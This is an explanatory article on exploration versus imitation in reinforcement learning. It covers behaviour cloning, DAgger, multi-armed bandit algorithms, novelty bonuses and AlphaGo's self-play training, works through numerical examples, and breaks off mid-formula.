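# Exploration in reinforcement learning and the limits of human examples

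## What do human examples teach a learner, and what does exploration add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Imitation learning trains a program to reproduce what people did in recordings of a task. Recordings show what people chose to do, while trial and error can also show what happens when the program does something nobody in the recordings did. Researchers use the term exploration for trying actions of uncertain value in order to learn about them. Engineers have used both methods, often together, to build game-playing programs, robots and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers now argue that language models have to learn from more than human writing, and their argument depends on how much a model can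 learn by copying alone.

### The basic terms

For example, a self-driving cart might carry boxes from a warehouse's loading bay to a shelf. The control program is the agent, and the warehouse is its environment. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, here the cart's position. At the first junction, the agent has three actions: turn left, turn right, or drive straight through a plastic curtain. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a probability for each action. The reward is a number that scores the result, here the negative of the trip's length in seconds, so shorter trips score higher. One complete trip is a rollout.

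The warehouse also has logs of 100 trips by ten human drivers, ten trips each. Each logged trip is a demonstration. Seven drivers always turned left, which takes 20 seconds, and the other three always turned right, which takes 30. Nobody drove through the curtain, so nobody found out that the passage behind it cuts the trip to 10 seconds.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their policy. A cart trained only on the logs would act but not adapt, because nothing that happened on its own trips would change how it drove.

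The same terms apply to a language model, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The state is the prompt plus all the tokens produced so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy, because it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) sets this out formally. Choosing a token appends it to the text, so the next state follows with certainty. A rollout is one whole response, which ends at a special end token or at a length limit. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that there are often more than 50,000 possible actions per step, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷ different ten-token responses, too many for any learner to try them all.

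### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it human writing, and at every position adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that came next. This is imitation learning, with the writers as mostly unintentional demonstrators. The model always continues from the correct preceding text rather than its own earlier guesses, which is called teacher forcing.

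In supervised fine-tuning, developers keep the same objective but change the data. They collect prompts paired with good responses written by people or a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce those responses. For example, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions that a larger model wrote.

In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own responses instead of copying example answers. Each response is scored, and training raises the probability of the tokens in responses that scored well and lowers it for those that scored badly. When a program does the scoring, by comparing the final answer with a known result or by running tests on code, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second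 model trained on people's judgements of responses. Many developers also add a penalty that keeps the model close to the base model, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training takes many attempts. Cheng and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 512 prompts at every training step, for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million responses (called rollouts) in total.

### Two objectives

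Imitation learning in its plainest form, which the literature calls behaviour cloning, minimises the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions:

−(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here N is the number of recorded choices, aᵢ is the action a demonstrator took in state sᵢ, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the policy assigns to that action. If that probability is 0.7, the penalty is 0.36 (with natural logarithms). The penalty rises to 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 and is infinite at zero.

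For the cart's junction, the average penalty is −0.7 log p(left) − 0.3 log p(right). Part of this sum is the entropy of the drivers' choices, which measures how spread out they were and doesn't depend on the policy. The rest measures the gap between the policy and the drivers, which is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly. The penalty is therefore lowest when the policy goes left 70% of the time, right 30% and straight on 0%. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the copier reproduces the demonstrators' mixture of behaviour, including their slow trips.

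Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward instead. For a language model the quantity is E[R(x, y)], the average score R of a response y that the policy samples for a prompt x. No demonstration appears in it. For the cart, the two objectives rank the same policies in opposite orders:

| Left / right / straight on | Imitation penalty (lower is better) | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% / 0% | 0.61 | 23 seconds |
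| 90% / 10% / 0% | 0.76 | 21 seconds |
| 35% / 15% / 50% | 1.30 | 16.5 seconds |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | infinite | 10 seconds |

With each row, the cart gets faster and the imitation penalty rises. The penalty measures only how much the cart's behavior differs from the drivers', regardless of whether the drivers were right.

Cheng and colleagues prove something similar for language models, in a simplified setting where a model first picks a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. Fine-tuning reinforces the strategies that appeared in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning amplifies every strategy that is valid on the training problems, whether or not a demonstrator used it. The proof assumes a fixed library of strategies, each of which the base model already uses with some probability, so it covers only the choice among existing strategies, not where new ones might come from.

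Demonstrations are still a useful source of information. With the logs, the cart reaches the shelf on its first trip, while a cart that steered at random might take a very long time to arrive anywhere. Demonstrations can also convey things that are hard to write down as a reward. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. It also notes that methods trained on human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not.

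### Errors that compound

A learner that copies human demonstrations can perform worse than the demonstrators even when it matches them closely at each step. Good cart drivers keep to the middle of the aisle, so logs of their driving contain hardly any examples of a cart that has drifted against the shelving. A small steering error can put the learner in a position the logs don't cover, where it is more likely to err again and drift even further from the examples.

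Suppose a task lasts T steps, and the copier errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in states like those in the demonstrations. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first error and loses one unit at each remaining step. The chance of an error during the run is about εT, and the first error comes on average about halfway through, with T/2 steps left. The expected loss is therefore about εT²/2, which grows with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a run of 100 steps loses about 5 units and a run of 200 steps loses about 19. If the copier could recover immediately after each error, the losses would be 0.1 and 0.2.

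Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved the general bound, εT², and gave an example in which a copier's losses grow at that rate. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the remedy that became standard, DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Like ordinary copying, DAgger first trains a policy on expert demonstrations. The policy then acts on its own, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there, so the new examples cover the states where the learner goes wrong. DAgger adds these examples to the old ones, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle.

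The guarantee changes from εT² to uεT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to T. When a mistake can't be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Plain copying did not improve as the human driver supplied more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The plain copier often got stuck against obstacles, a position that never appeared in its training data,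 and more demonstrations did not help. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get free and covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in an average stage.

Language models seem exposed to the same problem. They train on correct text, but in use they continue from their own output, so a mistake in a calculation becomes part of the state for every later step. But theorists now treat the square law as a worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that when an expert always acts the same way in the same state, plain copying can achieve losses that grow only in proportion to T. This requires the log-probability objective above, one set of parameters for every step, and a model that can represent the expert's policy. In their simplified experiments with text generation, the copier's performance depended little on length, although they call those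 results more nuanced than the ones from games and simulated robots. When the expert's choices vary at random, the square law can return. For robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as a steering angle, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that losses can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

DAgger involves a kind of exploration, since the learner visits states that no demonstrator visited, but the labels for those states are still the expert's opinion. If the cart accidentally drove through the curtain, a driver who had never been in the passage might well label every position in it "turn back", and the cart would learn to turn back.

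### Can a copier beat the people it copies?

A copier seems unable to outperform its best demonstrator. This is nearly a theorem for a copier that acts out exactly what it has learned. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers several experts who contribute equally to the data and face the same situations. The ideal copier reproduces the average of their policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. In the cart example, the copier takes 23 seconds and the best drivers take 20.

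A copier can get around the theorem by acting differently on the probabilities it has copied. If three experts answer yes/no questions with independent errors, and each is right 70% of the time, a copier that picks an expert at random for each question is also right 70% of the time. A copier that gives the answer most of the experts would give is right whenever at least two of them are. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so this copier is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such experts, it would be right 92% of the time.

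A language model can do this without any change in training if its temperature is lowered. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable option. At temperature 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. At temperatures close to zero, it nearly always picks the most likely option, which amounts to a majority vote of the people in its training data.

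A majority vote doesn't always improve accuracy. If the three experts share the same misconceptions, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each expert alone. If their errors are independent but each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than any one of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained small language models (50 million parameters) to predict the next character in records of human games from Lichess, leaving out games by players above a chosen rating. The models received no board, rules or ratings. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1450 to 1500 against weak settings of the chess program Stockfish. The gain came mostly from a small number of positions, where the lower temperature removed occasional blunders.

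A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players differ less from one another, and they did find less variety in those players' moves. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but the gap between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated player isn't just slips, and a vote among 1500-rated players can't close it. All these ratings are far below those of the best chess engines, which had long since passed the best human players. The experiment is useful because the source of the improvement is clear. Zhang and colleagues described the effect as "just denoising of errors" and said it was no evidence that a model could produce solutions beyond a human expert.

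Later work found more ways for a model to outperform the experts it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, and their errors were random, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Even an expert who is usually wrong helps here, because experts who know a fact all give the same answer, while the wrong answers are spread over many possibilities.

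A second experiment gave each expert a speciality. The model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The model learns to answer a question about law as the people who usually write about law would, so it doesn't need a vote among the experts. This helps explain how a chatbot can cover more subjects than any one person.

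The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer, because each answer required combining a fact known to one expert with a fact known to another. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it could write down the intermediate step. Combining known facts this way yields answers that appear nowhere in the training data, but every part of those answers came from some expert. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not capture "skill discovery".

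Combining demonstrators also has costs. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, argue that chess models trained on thousands of players drift towards average play and suppress rare but effective strategies. They trained separate copies of a small model on the games of individual grandmasters, then joined five of them with a component that picks the most suitable copy for each position. The combination did better against Stockfish than any single copy, and better than models trained on pooled games. It beat these other imitators, but that doesn't mean it plays as well as the grandmasters. The single copies scored only around 0.6 points a game against Stockfish's weakest setting, although they had learned from games among players with an average rating above 2800. This shows how far a copy can fall below the original, but it doesn't set a limit on imitation in general,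 because the models were small and lost immediately if they made an illegal move.

The mechanism that removes blunders also suppresses rare good strategies, because a vote discards uncommon moves whether they are good or bad. Suppose one of the 100 logged trips had gone through the curtain. A faithful copier would send the cart that way once in a hundred trips, and a copier at low temperature would never do so. Under reinforcement learning, that one fast trip would earn a higher reward than the other 99, so training would make it more frequent.

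The actual logs contain no trip through the curtain, so imitation has nothing to average or recombine. Its training signal compares the policy with what people did, so it can't test an action that nobody tried. Reinforcement learning can, but only if the policy takes the action, which risks failures such as hitting a wall behind the curtain. A cart that starts with a 1% chance of driving through on each trip will need about 100 trips, on average, to find the passage. A cart that copies the logs perfectly starts with no chance, and it will never receive a reward behind the curtain, however large, unless something makes it explore.

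## How should a learner divide its tries between exploring and exploiting?

The cart has to explore to find the passage behind the curtain, but if it tries a new route on every trip, it gains nothing from the fast routes it has already found. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best so far. Mathematicians have studied the trade-off between the two since the 1930s, mostly in a problem simple enough to solve almost completely.

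### The multi-armed bandit

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), each with a fixed but unknown chance of paying out. On each turn the gambler pulls one arm and sees whether it pays, but not what the other arms would have paid. The aim is to win as much as possible over T turns. A website that picks a headline for each visitor faces the same problem. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the original application was medical trials, where doctors want useful data but also want to give the worse treatment to as few patients as possible.

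Regret is the total reward lost by not having chosen the best arm from the start:

R(T) = μ*T − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here μ(a) is the average payout of arm a, μ* is the average payout of the best arm, and aₜ is the arm the learner pulls on turn t. The formula uses average payouts rather than actual winnings, so a lucky streak on a bad arm doesn't lower the regret.

Suppose there are two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise they give nothing. Each pull of A adds 0.2 to the regret, and each pull of B adds nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, a learner that always chose A would have a regret of 200, and one that tossed a coin for each pull would have a regret of about 100.

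A greedy learner tries each arm once and from then on pulls whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A pays on its first pull and B fails. B's average is then zero, and A's can never fall that low because A has paid once, so the learner never tries B again and loses 0.2 per pull on average. This unlucky start adds 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 per pull to the expected regret, or about 32 over 1,000 pulls. Other unlucky sequences can also leave the learner pulling only A, so the true figure is higher. The regret grows linearly with time, because the learner cannot find out that B is better by pulling A.

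### Exploring on a schedule

The simplest fix is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the learner pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, and with probability ε it picks one of the K arms at random. It therefore pulls the best-looking arm with probability 1 − ε + ε/K and each other arm with probability ε/K. With two arms and ε = 0.1, these probabilities are 95% and 5%.

After the unlucky start, B now gets about one pull in twenty, and its average eventually overtakes A's. But the random pulls never stop, so even after the learner settles on B, 5% of its pulls still go to A, which lowers its average reward per pull by 0.01. This is much better than being stuck on A, but the regret still grows linearly.

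Explore-then-commit does all its exploring at the beginning. The learner pulls each arm N times, then chooses the arm with the better average for every remaining pull. For the two arms here and 1,000 pulls in all, the result depends heavily on N:

| Pulls of each arm before committing | Chance of committing to A | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 38 |
| 50 | 2.2% | 14 |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 40 |

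Ten pulls of each arm are too few to identify the better one reliably, while 200 waste pulls on A long after it is clearly worse. If N stays at 50 however long the game lasts, the 2.2% chance of settling on A permanently makes regret grow linearly here too.

A learner that knows T but not the gap between the arms can choose N with a rough calculation. After N pulls of each arm, the averages are accurate to about √(ln T / N), so if the learner commits to the wrong arm, that arm is probably worse by no more than about this amount. The total regret is at most about N + T√(ln T / N). The first term rises with N and the second falls, and they balance when N is around T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. Regret then also grows roughly as T^(2/3), so a game ten times as long has a little under five times the regret, or slightly more with the logarithm included.

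Another option is to shrink ε over time. In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved that regret grows only logarithmically if ε falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the turn number. This is because the number of random pulls grows in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t, which grows like ln t. But the learner has to know in advance roughly how much the best two arms differ in average reward.

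In their experiments on seven sets of arms, each with 100,000 pulls, a well-tuned version of this rule almost always did best. But no single setting worked for all seven, and performance fell quickly when the setting was wrong. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) kept ε constant in its experiments because an earlier study had found no practical advantage in shrinking it.

### Exploring where the uncertainty is

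Exploration schedules don't depend on what the learner has seen. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three arms. The first two have been pulled 1,000 times each and gave a reward 600 and 400 times, while the third has been pulled only five times and gave a reward twice. The second arm is almost certainly worse than the first, and the third might be better, but ε-greedy makes as many random pulls on the second as on the third.

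UCB1, the rule that Auer and colleagues introduced in the same paper, directs exploration towards arms the learner knows little about. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The learner tries each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the highest index:

index = average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

t is the total number of pulls so far, and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner pulls the arm and slowly grows while it pulls other arms.

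After the unlucky start, UCB1 pulls A again. Suppose A fails on that pull and the next. After four pulls, A has paid once in three tries and B has failed in its only try:

- A: 0.33 + √(2 ln 4 / 3) = 0.33 + 0.96 = 1.29
- B: 0 + √(2 ln 4 / 1) = 1.67

The learner pulls B, although B has never given a reward. If A had given a reward every time, UCB1 would still have returned to B on the seventh pull.

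The same formula limits the number of pulls wasted on A. Unless one of the averages is off by more than its bonus, which is rare, B's index is at least 0.6 and A's is at most 0.4 plus twice A's bonus. UCB1 can therefore choose A only while A's bonus is at least 0.1, which requires n to be at most 200 ln t. Auer and colleagues' full bound on the regret for these arms is about 40 ln T, plus a constant of less than 1. This worst-case bound is loose, and for games shorter than about 1,500 pulls it is higher than the regret of always pulling A.

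Thompson sampling uses random draws instead of a bonus. William Thompson proposed it for clinical trials in 1933, and researchers largely ignored it until the 2010s, when internet companies took it up for advertising and recommendations. For arms that either succeed or fail, the learner keeps a probability distribution, Beta(α, β), over each arm's success rate. The distribution's mean is α/(α + β). Each arm starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. On every turn, the learner draws one random rate from each arm's distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw.

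After the unlucky start, A's distribution is Beta(2, 1) and B's is Beta(1, 2). The learner pulls B next if B's draw beats A's, which happens with probability 1/6. In general, it pulls each arm with the probability that the arm is best, given the results so far. In Russo and colleagues' example, this gives the first arm 82% of the pulls, the third 18%, and the second practically none.

### Why regret has to keep growing

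Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that a learner cannot stop pulling A altogether, however strong the evidence against it, and still perform well on every other set of arms. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) gives a short proof that compares two possible worlds.

In the real world, A pays 0.4 and B pays 0.6. In the other world B is the same, but A pays slightly more than 0.6 and is the better arm. Only pulls of A can tell the two worlds apart. A run of results that looks like a payout rate of 0.4 could also occur in the other world through bad luck, and on average each further pull makes that explanation about 8% less likely. The exact rate comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish two distributions:

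0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.081

After n pulls of A, the chance of such bad luck is about e^(−0.081n). In the other world, a learner that gave up on A at this point would miss the best arm for nearly all the remaining pulls, so its expected loss there would be proportional to T × e^(−0.081n). To keep this loss small as T grows, n has to be at least about ln T / 0.081, or 12.3 ln T. Each of those pulls adds 0.2 to the regret in the real world, so the regret has to grow at least as fast as 2.47 ln T. Making the game ten times as long requires about 28 more pulls of A.

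| Rule | Growth of regret | Regret after a million pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Linear | At least 32,000 |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Linear | About 10,000 |
| Explore-then-commit, 50 pulls each | Linear | About 4,400 |
| UCB1 | Logarithmic | At most 554 |
| Thompson sampling | Logarithmic | About 34, by the long-run formula |

Thompson sampling reaches Lai and Robbins's limit in the long run, as does a refined version of UCB1. The limit doesn't apply to a learner that always pulls B, which has no regret here but has linearly growing regret wherever A is better. Kaufmann and Garivier also warn practitioners not to treat the logarithmic curve as a minimum at every moment, since it describes only very long games. Early on, before a learner has enough data to tell the arms apart, every rule's regret grows linearly, and with very many arms that phase may be all anyone observes.

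The logarithmic formulas also become less useful when two arms are nearly equal, because the constant in front of the logarithm grows as the gap shrinks. A tiny gap is hard to detect, but missing it loses little reward. With a gap of 0.01, pulling the worse arm 1,000 times loses only 10 units of reward on average. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the best single limit on lost reward that holds whatever the gap, and it grows with the square root of the product of the number of arms and the number of pulls.

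Regret isn't always the right measure. A company testing two versions of a website may care only about choosing the better one at the end, and developers who train a model usually care more about the final policy than about rewards during training. Kaufmann and Garivier treat this as a separate problem, called best-arm identification. Their formula implies that identifying the better of A and B with 95% confidence takes at least 132 pulls on average, and that the most efficient plan divides them equally between the arms. A learner trying to minimize regret would give A fewer than half of its pulls.

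### When an action decides what comes next

In a bandit problem, the learner can try any arm at any time. In most reinforcement learning problems, an action also changes the state, which determines what the learner can try next. For example, the cart can't test a turning deep inside the passage without first driving there.

Suppose the passage behind the curtain has ten forks with two turnings each, and every wrong turning leads back to the loading bay. The cart gets a reward only if it turns correctly ten times in a row. A cart that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, trips. ε-greedy can do far worse. If the cart has come to prefer the wrong turning at every fork, then with ε = 0.1, it has a 5% chance of turning correctly at each fork and about a one in ten trillion chance of doing so ten times in a row.

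A cart that records which turnings it has tried needs at most eleven trips. On each trip, it drives to the furthest fork it has reached and takes a turning it hasn't tried there. If that turning is wrong, it takes the other one next time, so it fails at most once per fork. A cart that relies on random jitter also tries new turnings, but it picks each one independently, so its choices rarely combine into a trip that reaches anywhere new. The cart with a record will repeat nine familiar turnings to test a tenth, which researchers often call deep exploration.

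Optimism can produce the same behaviour without a special rule for forks. The learner assumes that every action it has rarely tried leads to the highest reward consistent with the evidence so far, and plans the best route on that assumption. The route leads through familiar states towards unfamiliar ones. When the learner arrives, it either finds the reward or lowers its estimate and plans again. UCB1 applies this idea to problems with one state, and Go-playing programs later used related formulas to choose which moves to examine.

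Thompson sampling also extends to longer problems. Russo and colleagues describe a commuter looking for the fastest route to work. If the commute consists of ten forks with two roads each, there are 1,024 routes but only 20 roads, and the time spent on one road is evidence about the 512 routes that use it. Each morning, the commuter draws a plausible travel time for every road and drives the route that would be fastest if those times were correct. The commuter draws once per trip rather than once per fork, and so follows one consistent guess for the whole drive.

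### Bonuses for novelty and variety

Planning over every state is practical only when there are few enough to list. In larger problems, developers often add a bonus to the task's own reward. A count-based bonus has the form

reward + β / √N(s, a)

where N(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, including this one, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth and 0.1 the hundredth. Reinforcement learning already gives value to actions that lead to later rewards, and it treats the bonus in the same way. An ordinary turning becomes attractive if it leads to a part of the building where the cart has rarely been.

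Exact counts fail when states almost never repeat, as with camera images. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues proposed a pseudo-count for such cases. A program assigns a probability to each observation, and the pseudo-count depends on how much that probability rises after the program trains on the observation once more. A large rise indicates that the observation is new. Other methods reward the learner for observations that a program predicts badly. One of them, random network distillation, is known for its results on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Researchers have since adapted novelty bonuses to language models.

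An entropy bonus rewards variety in the policy's choices instead. Training maximises

expected reward + α × H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

H is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and α sets the weight of the bonus. For arms A and B, the policy that maximises this sum chooses B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2/α)). With α = 0.1, it chooses B 88% of the time and A 12%. With α = 0.02, it chooses A about once in 22,000 pulls.

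The entropy bonus keeps a policy from settling on one action before the learner has compared the alternatives, but it doesn't account for how much the learner already knows. With α = 0.1, the best policy still gives A 12% of the pulls after a million tries, so regret grows linearly unless developers reduce α over time. In the passage with ten forks, the bonus can at most make both turns equally likely at every fork, which gives the cart a 1 in 1,024 chance of success per trip. Some researchers instead reward the variety of states a learner visits, which encourages it to travel in a way that rewarding varied actions doesn't.

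### When a bonus rewards watching noise

Novelty bonuses are a kind of intrinsic reward, which is a reward based on the learner's own experience rather than on success at a task. They work well if the learner can learn something from whatever is new to it. In a bandit problem, for example, each pull of a rarely tried arm improves the learner's estimate of that arm's payout. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a simple problem in which the learner can't learn anything from what is new to it.

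Their example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the learner permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. In inspection mode, it finds out whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display goes dark. In play mode, the display stays on and shows partly random digits and colours when the learner presses buttons. The learner already knows the rule that generates them, so it can learn nothing from the display. The learner can hear the alarm in both modes.

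To find out about the machine, a learner should inspect it rather than wait. However long the machine has been silent, the alarm might still ring later, so waiting can't provide the information that an inspection would.

Viteri and colleagues first gave the learner a count bonus of 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times it has already seen the same observation. The four possible observations are labelled 0 to 3. After an inspection the learner sees almost only zeros, so its bonus shrinks, while the display keeps producing other labels. By their formulas, a learner that inspects gets a total bonus of at most 16.6 over 64 steps, while one that keeps pressing the right button in play mode gets at least 19.5. They proved that for any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

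Rewards for surprise fail for a similar reason. One common version gives a reward of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the learner gave to what it then saw. Under this rule, a learner that has established that a coin is fair still gets one bit for every toss. In the alarm problem, the policies that maximise this reward are exactly those that choose the display, whatever the weight on later rewards.

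Information gain does better because it rewards the learner for changes in its beliefs about which world it is in, for example one where the alarm will ring at a certain time or one where it never will. The display behaves identically in all these worlds, so watching it earns no reward, and the best policy over any fixed period is to inspect. But if the learner adds up information gain over unlimited time, the two modes tie at two bits each, because a learner in play mode eventually hears any alarm that is going to ring.

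Viteri and colleagues also proved that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the learner gives each some probability at the start, a policy that explores strictly better always has a higher total information gain. But two other rewards, which measure how far beliefs move at each step, were higher for learning three facts one at a time than for learning the same three and a fourth all at once.

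Rewarding variety (entropy) in the states visited doesn't solve the problem either. In a separate three-state example, every policy that maximised this entropy went to an uninformative random state and stayed there.

These results concern policies that maximise the bonus perfectly and have no other goal. A system that also receives a task reward, or whose developers gradually reduce the bonus, might behave differently and could pick up useful evidence during training. The environments are artificial. Viteri and colleagues cite work from 2013 that had already described the attraction of noise for surprise rewards. To this, Viteri and colleagues add exact proofs of which policies each bonus favours and how much information those policies miss.

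Information gain is also harder to use than a count. The version in the proofs needs a complete list of possible worlds and an exact calculation of how each observation changes their probabilities. Nobody has such a list for a video game or a real warehouse, so practical methods approximate the calculation with neural networks.

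## What did game-playing programs find that human play had not shown them?

The best-known evidence that exploration can go beyond human examples comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and despite decades of work, the strongest programs played only at amateur level until 2015.

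### AlphaGo and move 37

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two neural networks. DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through self-play, or games against itself. It trained the value network on self-play games to predict the winner from a given position. During a match, AlphaGo chose its moves using a tree search, which examines possible continuations. It used the policy network to select promising moves to examine, and the value network and quick simulated games to evaluate the resulting positions.

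In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016, a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of the second game against Lee. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators initially thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

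Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes as AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human was to play it. A program that only imitated people would therefore have played the move about once in 10,000 such positions, and never at a low sampling temperature. AlphaGo played it because its search found that it led to a better position than the usual moves did.

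The figure describes typical human play, though, not the limit of what people can find. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which DeepMind also gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo still used human games to decide which moves to examine. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in 2017, started with a single network whose settings were random. For any position, this network outputs a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points on the board, plus passing) and a value between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. Training repeated this cycle:

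1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined yet.
2. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program averages the estimate into the score of every move along the line.
3. The program chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one.
4. At the end of the game, the program records who won.
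5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities get closer to the search's choices and its values get closer to the actual results.
6. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and produces the next 25,000 self-play games.

At each position s in a simulation, the search follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

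Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gives it, and N is the number of simulations that have tried it. The sum runs over all moves b from that position, and c is a constant. Q exploits what the search has already found. The second term is a bonus for exploring. It shrinks as the search tries the move more often, like the UCB1 bonus, but unlike that bonus it is larger for moves the network gives a higher probability. Without this preference, 1,600 simulations would try each possible first move only about four times.

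Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Ninety tried move A, which has an average value of 0.10 and a network probability of 0.6. None tried move B, which has a network probability of 0.02 and a default value of zero until the search tries it.

- A: 0.10 + 0.6 × 10 / 91 = 0.17
- B: 0 + 0.02 × 10 / 1 = 0.20

The search tries B next. If the network values the resulting position at 0.4, B's total rises to 0.50 and the search keeps examining it. If the value is −0.5 instead, B's total falls to −0.40 and the search goes back to A.

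After 1,600 simulations, a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have a bonus of only 0.004, so the search would not examine it unless every alternative looked bad. The bonus would reach 0.1 only after a million simulations. To make sure self-play sometimes tests such moves, Silver and colleagues added noise at the root, the position where the search starts. They replaced each network probability p with 0.75p + 0.25η, where the η are random numbers that add up to 1, with most of the total going to about a dozen moves. If the unlikely move receives a fifth of the noise, its probability rises to about 5% and the search will examine it, though it can still reject the move if it turns out to be bad.

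The program also explores by choosing each of its first 30 moves at random, with probability proportional to the number of simulations each candidate move received, so that games develop differently. After that it exploits, always playing the move with the most simulations.

Step 5 minimises a loss with two main parts:

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

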